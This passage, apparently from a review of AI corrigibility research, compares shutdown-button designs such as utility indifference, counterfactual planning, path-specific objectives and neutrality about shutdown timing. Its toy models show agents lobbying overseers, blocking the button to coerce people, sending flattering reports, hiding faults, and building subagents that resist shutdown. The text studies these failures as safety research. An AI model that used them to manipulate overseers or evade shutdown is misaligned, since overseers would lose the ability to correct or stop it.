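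Another version depends on whether the guest would have received a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. This also removes the incentive, but Armstrong and O'Rourke say it is no use when people need an event to give them actual control over the agent. A stop button is such a case, since the agent has to respond to what people really do with it.

### Calculating compensation after the news

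Another remedy is to calculate the compensation later. The formula of Soares and colleagues does so from the agent's first action, before the coin lands. The term f_c in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* starts from the moment the button is pressed, when the agent has already lost the toss. It compensates for what the agent could still have earned, but not for losing the toss. Building the arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching. Armstrong and O'Rourke also calculate their corrective reward just after the agent's goal changes.

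Holtman simulated this choice in his car factory. He switched off lobbying and made building the arm free. At one time step, the agent could build its usual 10 cars, or build the arm and gamble. It made 20 cars if it won, but if it lost, it made none and the arm pressed the button.

| Chance of winning | No compensation | Compensation conditioned on the button, as in Soares and colleagues | f_c |
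|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Doesn't gamble | Gambles | Doesn't gamble |
| 40% | Doesn't gamble | Gambles | Doesn't gamble |
| 50% | Doesn't gamble | Gambles | Indifferent |
| 60% | Doesn't gamble | Gambles | Gambles |
| 70% | Gambles | Gambles | Gambles |

The agent without compensation needs better odds because an early press also loses it future profits from petrol cars. The agent with f_c bases its choice only on the odds of the gamble and ignores the arm. It can still cause a press, because it cannot gamble in the simulation without building the arm. Holtman's answer, as with the button itself, is to ensure that building such devices takes substantial resources, so that an agent that could place the same bet without one would not build it.

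Removing the conditions "given a press" and "given no press" from the formula does not alone remove the incentive to influence the overseers. Holtman tested a version without these conditions that still started its calculation one step before the press, so it counted the agent's last action again. If the agent had just built nine petrol cars while lobbying for an earlier press, the cars were worth 18 points under the normal goal and −18 under the shutdown goal. Subtracting the second value from the first gave the agent a bonus of 36 points when the press came. Later points count for less, so the bonus was worth more if the press came sooner. The agent lobbied for an earlier press when one round of lobbying could shift it by one, two or five steps, but not when a round could shift it by only 0.2 or 0.5.

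### The second toy world

Starting at the moment of correction creates a different problem, which Holtman found in 2020 by extending the factory scenario in which his indifferent agent had never lobbied. As before, people replace the agent's petrol-car goal with an electric-car goal after its sixth action, unless it lobbies for a delay. In the new version, if the agent keeps building petrol cars after the change, people conclude that something has broken and attack the factory, destroying only the equipment needed for petrol cars. The attack normally comes after three steps of unwanted production, but the agent can delay it by lobbying.

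The real agent never provoked this attack, because it switched to electric cars as soon as its goal changed. Yet it sometimes lobbied to delay the change. Holtman tested eleven levels of lobbying power, and the agent lobbied at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, but not at 0, 0.2, 0.3, 1, 2 or 5.

The cause is the part of the compensation that makes up for the agent losing its old goal. To calculate this part, the agent simulates a future in which people have changed the goal but the factory keeps making petrol cars. In this simulation, the people attack. The factory earns 20 points per step from petrol cars before the attack and 10 from electric cars afterwards, so a later attack increases the compensation. The real agent can delay the simulated attack by persuading real people to change its goal later.

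A rough calculation shows why lobbying becomes worthwhile at a power between 0.3 and 0.4. One round of lobbying loses the agent 2 points. At a power of 0.4, it delays the attack by 0.4 steps, which gains the agent 4 points, but only five or six steps later. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, as in Holtman's earlier simulations, those 4 points are worth between 2.1 and 2.4 at the time of lobbying, which is more than the 2 points lost. At a power of 0.3, the gain is 3 points, worth between 1.6 and 1.8 at the time of lobbying, which is less than the loss.

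The lobbying probably stops at a power of 1 because the simulated agent can also lobby after the change of goal. If each round of lobbying delays the attack by at least one step, the simulated agent can hold the attack off indefinitely, so starting before the change gains nothing. At a power of 0.5, constant lobbying after the change only stretches the three steps to about six. Any further delay has to come from the real agent lobbying before the change.

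Holtman finds it encouraging that the incentive disappears as the agent becomes more powerful. This seems to depend on people being as easy to lobby after the agent has ignored their instructions as they were before. If they stopped listening once it ignored them, even a very persuasive agent would have a reason to lobby them beforehand.

### Why the proof doesn't rule out the lobbying

Holtman proves that this agent is indifferent to who or what controls the future signals from its input terminal, a property he calls S2. Formally, S2 holds if the agent always takes the same action in two worlds that differ only in how those signals arise.

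The agent in the second toy world passes this test even though it lobbies. The test can compare two factories, one where the terminal works and another where a fault keeps the old signal in place for ever. In both, people try to change the goal after the sixth action, and the agent's simulation predicts an attack if petrol production continues. The agent lobbies equally in both, so its behaviour doesn't depend on what controls the signal. S2 requires the agent to behave the same way in both worlds, which doesn't rule out lobbying.

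The proof also assumes that the agent always receives a correct record of the previous signal alongside the current one, and that the signals inside its computing core affect the outside world only through its actions. Neither assumption rules out the attack, because people react to the cars they see the factory making. In Holtman's model, their opinions and plans are part of the rest of the world, which S2 doesn't make the agent indifferent to.

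His other main property, S1, requires the lobbying, because it makes the agent always choose the action that an agent with only the current goal would choose. An agent that would pursue petrol cars for ever, and expected an attack soon after people tried to correct it, would try to postpone the correction, so the indifferent agent must do the same. The second version of *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* acknowledges that an agent can meet all of the paper's requirements and still do some "lobbying for other reasons".

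Holtman accepts this limitation because he sees no way to measure manipulation directly without leaving loopholes. A camera system might detect a robot restraining someone on the way to the terminal, but that is only one form of manipulation. S2 refers only to the agent's internal workings, so a learning agent can satisfy it from startup, before it knows much about the effects of its actions. Holtman was looking for ways to reduce the remaining incentive, but was unsure whether anyone could remove it in every real case.

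### Which designs have which problem

In both problems, the agent assigns a value to a case in which no correction takes effect, and people's behaviour changes that value. With the coin, the agent influences which real situations count towards the case, while in the second toy world it influences what happens in a simulated one.

| Design | Reason to manage the news | Reason to head off imagined resistance |
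|---|---|---|
| Compensation conditioned on the button (Soares and colleagues) | Yes | Probably weak |
| Compensation calculated at the correction (Holtman) | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual planning (Holtman) | No | Yes |
| Causal indifference (Taylor) | No | Yes |

Fixing one problem in the indifference formula tends to create another. If the formula considers only cases where people chose not to press a working button, those people probably have little reason to attack, but the agent gains by influencing when they press. If the formula instead considers cases where pressing the button has no effect, influencing the press no longer helps, but the calculation includes people who want to stop the agent and find that they can't. Taylor's *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* describes this danger using the example of people who turn to bombs when their button jams. Holtman's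 simulation produces the same kind of incentive in a design that uses a compensation term.

Counterfactual planning makes the problem easier to see but doesn't remove it. Holtman notes that people in the planning world may attack because they have no working input terminal. His planner with a stop button seems open to the same problem, since the button doesn't work in its planning world either.

If designers can read and edit the planning world, they could change how its people fight back. Giving those people stronger weapons would make many agents less willing to start a conflict, but Holtman warns that it may make his input-terminal agent more dangerous. In the toy factory, an attack that ended all production would make each step of delay worth 20 points instead of 10, so lobbying would become worthwhile at about half the power.

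He suggests that removing some of people's weapons from the planning world would fit this agent better. If the agent can't foresee an attack, it has no reason to lobby real people to postpone one, but it also has no reason to avoid provoking one. The edit would therefore make the agent less cautious in any plan where the risk of retaliation had been restraining it.

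## Can the agent influence its overseers through channels the design leaves out?

An indifference design addresses only one motive for influencing overseers, the agent's interest in whether they press the stop button. The agent may still influence them to get something else, or as a by-product of its work, just as a factory owner with no interest in a river's fish may still kill them with waste.

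Holtman separates direct from indirect incentives to control the stop button. A direct incentive comes from how pressing the button would affect the agent's own prospects, and counterfactual planning removes it. An indirect incentive comes from any other way controlling the button would help the agent reach its goal. Holtman writes that designers will still have to find and manage indirect incentives.

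### Coercion

The simplest indirect incentive comes from a goal that refers to the button. If the reward function gives points for keeping people away from the button, the agent will keep them away.

In Holtman's more serious example, the agent's goal is to make paperclips, which has nothing to do with the button. The agent considers threatening to kill everyone in its planning world unless they help. Pressing the button doesn't affect the agent in that world, but the people there are modeled on real people, who presumably believe the button works. While they can reach it, they are likely to press it and refuse to help. If the agent blocks the button first, they are more likely to give in.

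Suppose ordinary work yields 100 units. A threat yields 300 if it succeeds and 50 if it fails, because people stop cooperating. If people can reach the button, 10% of threats succeed, so a threat is worth 75 on average. If the agent first spends 5 units on blocking the button, 60% succeed, and the plan is worth 195. The agent therefore blocks the button to make its threat more likely to succeed, even though it gains nothing from avoiding a press.

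Holtman advises overseers, whether people or automated systems, to watch for this move and press the button before the agent can block it. If the overseers would always press it in time in the agent's planning world, the agent has no reason to try. Suppose instead that the agent might succeed, but that failing would expose the plan and leave it worth 70. The agent will then try if it thinks its chance of success is more than 24%.

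The interlock that stops the agent when its expected utility exceeds a ceiling may also help. If the plan is very likely to work, the interlock stops the agent before its first step. With a ceiling of 150, that happens when the agent's chance of winning the race is above 64%. Between 24% and 64%, coercion has a higher expected utility than ordinary work but not high enough to trigger the interlock, so the ceiling gives no protection against an agent that is only moderately confident.

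An agent with the compensation term of Soares and colleagues might make the threat without touching the button. Its formula covers only cases in which nobody presses the button. If people respond to a threat by either giving in or pressing, those are the cases in which they give in. The agent therefore values the threat at 300, as if it were certain to succeed, for the same reason that it manages the news.

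### The signal and the device

Holtman's input-terminal agent is indifferent to the digital signal that reaches its computing core, but his models treat the physical terminal as part of the rest of the world, along with the factory and the people. The agent may therefore have a use for the terminal, such as replacing broken sensors with its parts or melting it down to make paperclips.

Holtman's remedy is to ensure the agent can always get the same materials elsewhere with less effort. The designers could put the terminal far from the factory and keep spare parts and scrap metal close by. If the terminal's parts are worth 3 units and the trip to fetch them uses 5, the agent will leave them alone.

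The designers can't write these facts into the planning world, because the agent's learning system builds that world from what it observes. They have to make the facts true in the real world and rely on the agent to learn them correctly. Holtman suggests making the arrangements easy to recognise. The protection also depends on prices and supplies. If the nearby scrap runs out and the terminal's parts rise in value to 6 units, the trip becomes worthwhile.

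Designers may also overlook equipment the button depends on. Suppose the overseers press it with a remote-controlled robotic arm. An agent that makes paperclips could take the arm apart for its metal, without aiming to avoid shutdown, and the overseers could no longer press the button. The agent could also knock the button by accident while moving something else.

Theorem 6 covers the case where scrapping the arm gives the agent a small gain in normal utility. The arm is still at risk if the gain is zero, because a plan that scraps it and a plan that spares it are then both worth 100, whatever the chance of a press, and nothing in the agent's goal favours the safer plan. If the agent makes 100 such choices and each has a 1% chance of disabling the arm, the chance that the arm survives them all is about 37%.

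The programmers could add to U_N a penalty for damaging the arm. But the button exists because U_N may contain mistakes, and leaving out this penalty could be one of them.

### Influence as a by-product of work

People's opinions are also part of the agent's environment. By Theorem 4, an agent with a compensation term won't give up normal utility merely to change the chance that the button is pressed. But the theorem doesn't rule out actions that change this chance and also help with the agent's work. Soares and colleagues note that many manipulative actions don't involve giving up normal utility to change this chance.

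Suppose the agent in the workshop writes progress reports for its overseers. After an honest report, its work is worth 100 units and there is a 50% chance that the overseers will press the stop button. A flattering report brings in extra funding worth 5 units and lowers the chance of a press to 10%. The agent ignores the lower chance of a press and sends the flattering report because 105 is more than 100. The overseers are misled as badly as they would be if the agent had sent it to avoid a press.

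Indifference also gives the agent no reason to tell its overseers what they need to know. If the effort of writing a warning would lower the agent's utility from 100 to 99.9, and the warning would only help people decide whether to press the button, the agent doesn't write it. Soares and colleagues want a corrigible agent to repair broken safety measures, or at least to tell its programmers about them, but an indifferent agent that notices a loose cable behind the button gains nothing by mentioning it.

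The agent will communicate when this serves its normal goal, for example when it needs permission to buy materials. But it then has a reason to say whatever is most likely to get permission, which may not be what the overseers need to know.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define what an agent would have to do for people to keep control of its shutdown. Their main example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It may be able to shape the conversation so that users don't ask it to stop, and may open a new chat window when they do. Preventing only one of these behaviours would not give users control.

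In their notation, H = 0 means that a person requests shutdown, and S = 0 means that the agent and all its subagents have stopped. U measures how well things go for people, with 0 as a neutral level. They set three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If a request comes, the agent stops with certainty, even in situations where nobody would normally make one.
- **Vigilance:** people request shutdown whenever, given what they know, they can expect a better result from stopping the agent than from letting it continue. They may also request it more often than this.
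- **Caution:** E[U if the agent stops] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down leaves people no worse off, on average, than the neutral level.

Carey and Everitt call a policy that meets all three conditions "shutdown instructable" and prove that it can't leave people below the neutral level of 0 on average. When stopping is better, a vigilant person requests it and the obedient agent stops. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The average result is therefore at least as good as if the agent always stopped, and because the agent is cautious, always stopping would average 0 or above.

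Caution is necessary because an agent can avoid shutdown by becoming indispensable. Suppose an agent takes over a city's electricity network and runs it in a way that leaves people at −5, where 0 is the neutral level. The old control system no longer works, so stopping the agent would leave them at −50. A vigilant overseer doesn't ask the agent to stop, since −5 is better than −50. The agent would obey if asked, and nobody has been deceived, but people are still worse off than neutral. Caution rules this policy out because stopping the agent would leave people below 0.

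An indifferent agent may become indispensable even though it has no reason to prevent a press of its stop button, because replacing the old control system is efficient and keeping a spare one running uses resources. The spare would be needed only after a shutdown, so the agent has no reason to maintain it, just as it has none to maintain a stop function in a subagent.

Vigilance is also limited by what people know. Suppose a plan gains people 2 units in 90% of cases and loses them 10 in the rest. If overseers can't tell the cases apart, they can expect 0.8 units from letting the agent continue, so a vigilant overseer doesn't ask it to stop. If they could identify the bad cases, they would stop the agent in those and average 1.8. Carey and Everitt argue that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information. This seems too strong, since the agent in this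 example could withhold information about the bad cases and still satisfy their definition.

If the plan went wrong in 20% of cases, its expected value would be −0.4 and a vigilant overseer would have to stop it every time. Better information would let the overseer stop the plan only in the bad cases and keep its benefits in the others. Carey and Everitt note more generally that people who know more about the agent's plans can remain vigilant with fewer requests.

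The definition also permits some manipulation. In one example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the cure and the manipulation together are better for people than shutdown, a vigilant overseer lets the agent continue. The agent could even manipulate people into being vigilant.

Carey and Everitt nevertheless prefer these conditions to a weaker one, that the agent shuts down whenever this would be better for people. A chatbot could meet the weaker condition by manipulating a user, working out what the user really wants, and doing the opposite of what the user says. If the user then came to care mainly about being obeyed, the user would be worse off (−1) than if the chatbot had shut down (0). Their Theorem 14 shows that obedience and vigilance together prevent this. The two conditions are equivalent to leaving people at least as well off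 as shutdown would, however people's wishes and behaviour change, as long as the change doesn't make people less vigilant.

### An obedient agent that manipulates

Indifference designs mainly address one of these conditions, obedience. Carey and Everitt's guarantees for utility indifference and causal indifference both assume the other two. The guarantee for utility indifference assumes that every first action that is best for the normal goal keeps people vigilant, and that every available policy leaves people at or above the neutral level if the agent stops.

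They give an example in which the assumption about vigilance fails for both designs. An overseer wants the agent to stop in half of cases and continue in the other half. The agent first chooses whether to manipulate the overseer. Without manipulation, the overseer requests shutdown exactly when they want it. Manipulation has a 50% chance of working, and if it works, an overseer who wants shutdown doesn't request it.

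The agent's normal reward is 1 for continuing to run, plus a bonus γ if it manipulates the overseer. The bonus can be any positive number and represents an ordinary benefit of manipulation, such as keeping a chatbot's user engaged. After a shutdown request, the agent loses 1 point if it is still running.

Utility indifference then leads to manipulation in these steps:

1. The agent ranks its first actions by the normal reward it expects if no request comes.
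2. Given no request, it will keep running, so manipulation is worth 1 + γ and honesty is worth 1.
3. It manipulates the overseer, even if γ is only 0.001.
4. It then obeys whatever the overseer says.

The results for the overseer are:

| Case | Probability | Result if the agent is honest | Result if the agent manipulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the agent to continue | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wants shutdown, manipulation fails | 25% | 0 | 0 |
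| Wants shutdown, manipulation works | 25% | 0 | −4 |
| Average | | 0.75 | −0.25 |

Carey and Everitt give the same average of −1/4 for the manipulating agent, which is worse than the 0 the overseer would get from shutting it down. Their printed formulas don't quite fit their explanation, because the utility function gives −1 when the overseer wants the agent to continue, which would make the average −1.5. The table uses 1.5 instead of −1 to match their stated result. The manipulating agent does worse than shutdown with either value.

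Causal indifference doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate. The agent imagines two cases, one with a stop request and one without. Manipulation can't change whether a request occurs in either case, but it still earns the bonus in the case without one, so the manipulating policy scores higher by γ. The agent then stops only if the manipulated overseer asks it to.

The example shows that the agent ignores the size of the harm, though it assumes that manipulation helps with the normal goal and so doesn't show how often this would happen. Even if the overseer lost 4 million instead of 4, a bonus of 0.001 would be enough for the agent to choose manipulation, much as a tiny saving is enough to decide whether a subagent gets a stop function.

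### Penalties for manipulation

Soares and colleagues argue that an agent penalized for manipulating people would still have a motive to do it, and would search for methods the penalty doesn't cover.

They compare adding a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. It would be better to stop the toaster from overheating. Likewise, they want to remove the agent's motive to manipulate people rather than oppose it with a second motive.

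The case for penalties is stronger for an agent with an indifference design than for an ordinary agent, because the design partly removes the motive to find loopholes in them. Holtman rejected penalties as the main protection for his input terminal because an agent could gain a huge reward by typing in its own reward function, which would strongly motivate it to find loopholes. He first uses the balancing term to remove that motive, and accepts that penalising the agent for restraining people might sometimes add another layer of safety.

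Suppose a detector catches 1% of manipulation and the penalty is 1,000 units. The agent then expects to lose 10 units each time it manipulates someone. This would deter an agent that could gain 5 units from a flattering report, but not one that could gain 10,000 by taking over the terminal. Even the first agent would gain from finding a flattering phrase that the detector never catches. Removing the larger motive leaves the agent less to gain from finding loopholes, but the objection from Soares and colleagues still applies to any motives that remain.

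A penalty for manipulation would also require a way to detect it. Engineers can build a sensor that detects when a robot breaks a vase, but Holtman argues that they can't build one that reliably detects manipulation.

Measuring how an action changes the chance of a button press wouldn't solve this. An agent that repairs a dangerous fault makes its overseers less likely to press the button, and so does one that hides the fault. Penalizing every action that lowers this chance would discourage good work along with deception.

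Carey and Everitt's definition of vigilance separates these two cases, since hiding the fault can stop people from requesting a shutdown they need. But the definition refers to what is really good for people. A designer who could write that down would have little need for a stop button, because the agent could pursue it directly. Carey and Everitt suggest partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, agents trained to explain their plans' consequences, and tools that inspect a system's internal workings for signs of lying. They expect some of these to fall short of their standard, which requires vigilance to be certain.

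### Blocking a causal path

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the motive to manipulate without defining manipulation. In one of their examples, a content recommender may do better by making its users' preferences more predictable than by serving the preferences they already have. Rewarding it for producing the "right" preferences would require someone to decide what those are.

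"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Political beliefs may be delicate because ranking them could be unethical, and a market price may be because deliberately influencing it is illegal. An overseer's judgement about when to press the button seems to fit the definition.

Their method starts with a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. If a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action through a delicate part of the world to its reward, the agent may have a reason to control that part. A path-specific objective removes this reason by ignoring effects that travel along the chain:

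1. The designers choose a default action, ā, such as sending an honest report.
2. The agent works out what value the delicate part, Z, would take after the default action.
3. For every other action, it calculates its reward as if Z still had that value.
4. It takes the action with the highest result.

If Z is the overseers' trust, the workshop agent now judges a flattering report as if it left their trust unchanged. Suppose flattery takes 1 unit of extra work and brings in 5 units of funding by raising trust. There is also a ready-made template that happens to be flattering and saves 1 unit of work:

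| Report | Ordinary score | Score with trust held at the honest level |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100 | 100 |
| Flattering, with extra work | 104 | 99 |
| Flattering template | 106 | 101 |

The agent no longer tries to flatter people. It still uses the template because that saves work, and its overseers' trust rises as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation. They want an agent that doesn't use the delicate part of the world as a means to its goal, though it may still change that part.

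Carey and Everitt describe causal indifference as a special case of this method, in which the designers block the path from the agent's first action to the shutdown request. This helps explain the counterexample with the bonus γ, where manipulation also earns a reward by another, unblocked path. In the workshop, an agent that ignores its effect on requests would still flatter its overseers to get more funding.

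Blocking more paths can also remove useful incentives. If the designers hold people's beliefs at their default values, the agent gains nothing by misleading people, but also nothing by warning or teaching them. An agent whose job is to train new staff would gain nothing from its lessons. To avoid this, the designers would have to separate good influence from bad when they drew the diagram, which is close to the problem the method was supposed to avoid.

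Even with the right diagram, the method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare something stable to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives careless handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and encounter many different influences. Overseers may be less protected if most of what they know about an agent comes from that agent. Designers can show that something is unstable by finding ordinary behaviour that harms it, but Farquhar and colleagues call proving stability an open challenge.

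Armstrong and Gorman raised another problem in 2021. An agent may systematically influence something it has no incentive to influence, if that thing is statistically related to its reward. For example, designers might score a recommender by how much its articles would appeal to users whose opinions never changed. The recommender would do well by choosing articles that agree with those opinions, and reading them could make the opinions more extreme. Such side effects would all push in the same direction, so they wouldn't cancel out over time as random ones might.

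Experiments usually can't measure the quantity that the agent is supposed to maximise. An experimenter can observe how much funding overseers give after an honest report or a flattering one, but not how much they would give if they read the flattering report and trusted the agent only as much as readers of the honest one do. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify these path-specific effects, except within a single time step. The agent has to calculate them from a model of its overseers, so a mistake in the model could still leave it with a reason to influence the overseers.

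## Do other approaches handle successors and manipulation better?

Most indifference designs give an agent no reason to keep its subagents stoppable or its overseers well informed. Other designs are meant to make agents accept shutdown in different ways, such as leaving gaps in their preferences, ranking safety above the task, or making shutdown itself the goal. Some handle subagents or manipulation better, but usually by assuming that the designers can already recognise a dangerous subagent or that the overseers already know what the agent is doing.

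### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley, whose theorem links any preference about shutdown to interference with the button, proposes training agents that have no such preference. The agent may prefer one trajectory (the whole course of its life up to shutdown) to another of the same length, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and has no preference if it sometimes chooses each.

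This differs from ordinary indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two envelopes, each holding three dollars, will take whichever one gains an extra dollar. Someone torn between careers as an accountant and a clown may stay torn after the accountant's salary rises by a dollar. Thornley wants the agent to stay torn between short and long lives no matter how much better one becomes. A compensation term, by contrast, must keep the two sides exactly equal.

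Real agents can't simply choose a length, because each action leads to early or late shutdown with some probability. Thornley argues that a competent agent with these gaps will be "neutral", meaning that it won't pay to move probability from one length to another. In the same way, someone with no favourite ice cream flavour won't bribe the seller to rig a prize wheel. One of Thornley's examples is an agent that makes paperclips:

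| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because resisting has the higher expected value (1.8 against 1.2). A neutral agent compares the actions separately at each length. Allowing shutdown is better whether shutdown comes early (1 against 0) or late (3 against 2), so the agent allows it.

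Often one action is better at some lengths and worse at others. In a fuller version of the proposal, the agent therefore gives each length a fixed weight, multiplies that weight by the utility it expects given that length, and adds up the results. The agent then behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when shutdown comes. Causal indifference also uses fixed weights. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that Thornley's rule treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed, and therefore counts the design as less than fully corrigible.

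### What the training experiments found

To train such an agent, Thornley lowers its reward when it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length, and prevents it from remembering its earlier choices. Its best policy is then to choose lengths at random and do as well as it can at each one. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), Thornley and co-authors trained simple agents this way in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. The agents learned to vary the length and to pursue their goal effectively at each length.

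Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to agents controlled by deep neural networks and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The gridworld agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents with a conventional reward, depending on the learning algorithm. The team then gave the language models a kind of choice that they hadn't met in training, in which they could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these results:

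| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The training clearly carried over to the new choices, but not completely. A neutral agent should never give something up to influence shutdown, but these models still gave that option a substantial probability. A model that picked its actions at random according to these probabilities, with a 0.30 chance of taking that option each time, would take it at least once in ten independent choices about 97% of the time. A model that always took its most likely option would almost never do so.

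Thorstad objects that the usefulness score can miss a loss of performance. The score compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a life of that length. Suppose the best short life yields 1 coin and the best long life yields 100. An agent that picks between them with equal probability averages 50.5 coins, and an agent that always extends its life collects 100, yet both get the maximum usefulness score. Thorstad points out that this gap can grow without limit.

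Thornley expects deployed agents to be uncertain how long they will run, so they wouldn't need to choose at random between a short life and a long one. Neutrality would still have a drawback. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent that manages a user's money can earn $1 or steal $2. Stealing makes early shutdown very likely, and a longer life would bring in another $100. The agent still steals, because it ends up a dollar ahead whether its life is short or long. Thornley answers that people can shut this agent down and retrain it to avoid stealing.

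### Would a neutral agent build neutral subagents?

Neutrality applies to how long the agent itself runs. In the heavy-machinery example, software without a stop function is worth slightly more no matter when the agent stops, so a neutral agent leaves the stop function out. Neutrality has no compensation term to cancel the harm that the machines do later, so a goal that included this harm could change the agent's choice. But in Thornley's examples, each trajectory ends at shutdown and nothing after it counts.

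In an online discussion, a reader asked Thornley how to keep such an agent from preferring to create agents that resist shutdown. Thornley replied that it's hard to ensure that agents always prefer shutdownable subagents, but gave several reasons to expect less trouble in practice. An agent can easily copy itself, and its copies will be neutral too. To make a capable agent that isn't neutral, it would probably have to run a training process, and would then have the problem of getting the new agent to do what it wants. People could also watch for such training projects more easily than for every possible form of resistance. And a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide a project just to avoid shutdown.

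These are good reasons to expect copies rather than newly trained rivals. They don't apply to the software for the heavy machinery, which needs no training, or to a model that someone else has already trained and the agent only has to start.

Even copies may cause a problem that Thornley doesn't discuss. He defines shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so a neutral robot will still avoid being hit by a car. For one copy, the loss of another seems to be an accident of this kind. Suppose two copies each make ten cars per step, and the overseers are about to switch one of them off. If the other copy can block the signal by giving up one car, it gains the ten cars that the first copy makes in each further step. Each copy would accept its own shutdown but have a reason to prevent the other's. A single signal that stopped all the copies together would seem to remove this motive.

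### What neutrality leaves open about overseers

A neutral agent won't sacrifice anything it values to persuade people to leave it running. But it may still mislead them for other reasons. The workshop agent, for example, could write a flattering report to get extra funding.

Thornley considers a related worry, that an agent might build something harmful in secret because people would destroy it if they knew. He replies that people who discovered the project would probably shut down the agent, and that a neutral agent gains nothing by avoiding shutdown. This seems less convincing for smaller offences. Overseers who find a wasteful order may just cancel it and let the agent carry on, which gives the agent a reason to hide it.

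Neutral agents can also manage the news, because they judge an action by what they expect given each possible shutdown time. In Thornley's example, an agent that makes $2 whatever happens is waiting for the result of a coin toss. After a bad result, it earns nothing more and runs until the later shutdown time. After a good result, it could earn another $3, but there is an 80% chance that it will be shut down first. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf after a good result, lowering the chance of early shutdown in that case to 20%.

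Given late shutdown, the agent expects $2.50 without the robot and about $3.33 with it, because the robot makes late shutdown better evidence of a good result. Given early shutdown, it expects $2 either way. So if building is free, the agent builds the robot, a subagent that resists shutdown, even though it would not resist shutdown itself. If it weights early and late shutdown equally, it would pay up to about 42 cents for the robot.

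Thornley thinks this will rarely matter. The agent has to commit itself before the news arrives, because afterwards it gains nothing by using resources to resist. Making the commitment takes resources, and the way that uses the fewest will probably be easy for people to notice. In the example, a robot that costs $1 isn't worth building. Like Holtman's advice about the stop button, this defence depends on how many resources are needed, and it would weaken if agents could set up automated processes with very few.

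### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi gives an agent five separately weighted goals. In order of priority, the agent should defer to a human, preserve access to the off switch, tell the truth, avoid large or irreversible effects, and do the task. He proves that no single reward function can meet all five corrigibility requirements in every environment of a certain kind, such as one where the agent can rewrite its own reward.

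In each round of Nayebi's model, the agent can act immediately, propose an action and wait for the human's answer, or switch itself off. Waiting earns +1 for deference, and the other two choices earn −1. The agent also earns +1 if all its messages are true and −1 if any is false.

Suppose the weights are 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1, and the task is worth between −10 and 10. Acting without permission instead of waiting loses 2 × 100 = 200 points. The agent could gain at most 190 in return (120 for truthfulness, 50 for lower impact and 20 for the task), so it waits. Preserving the switch doesn't enter this sum, presumably because waiting leaves the switch intact. The agent also tells the truth, because a lie loses 120 points and can gain at most 70. Theorem 1 states how large the gaps between the weights must be for the agent to defer, keep the switch working and tell the truth in a single round.

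In Nayebi's design, an agent creates subagents through a special "spawn" action, which by definition gives each new agent the same five goals. The fourth corrigibility requirement therefore holds as long as nobody overwrites the goals afterwards. But Nayebi's examples of ordinary actions include writing, and an agent could presumably write the control software for heavy machinery without using the spawn action. The agent would have to ask first, which gives the overseers a chance to refuse, though they would still need to notice that the software had no stop function.

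The truthfulness goal might not help them notice. An agent that sends no messages gets the full +1, because it has told no lies. It could also choose true statements that make its plan look good. Nayebi's design forbids manipulation by lying, which an indifference design doesn't, but an agent can still mislead people by leaving things out. To show that people benefit, he assumes they are vigilant, so the design relies on well-informed overseers but doesn't require the agent to inform them.

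The guarantee is also much weaker over several rounds. Theorem 3 limits the chance that an agent with imperfectly learned goals will act without approval, lie or do something irreversible. It assumes that three safety margins are all larger than

2Mγ / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor, the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. M is the sum of the first four weights plus the largest possible contribution from the task. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent with a discount factor that low barely plans ahead. Holtman's simulated agents used 0.9.

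The theorem also multiplies the effect of any error by a factor that grows quickly with the number of rounds. If γ is 0.1, this factor is 11,111 for five rounds and over a billion for ten. Nayebi separately tracks the gradual loss of human control on a scale from 0 to 1. Over ten rounds without a safety failure, his formula only caps the chance of passing 0.9 at about 96%. A further guarantee, that people benefit over many rounds, requires every safe round to earn at least the highest possible task score and allows no error.

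Nayebi presents the remaining work as ordinary machine learning, in which developers learn good measures of deference, honesty and impact. Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties also applies to these measures, because an agent could do its task better by finding an error in the honesty measure.

### Rewarding the agent for what it predicts

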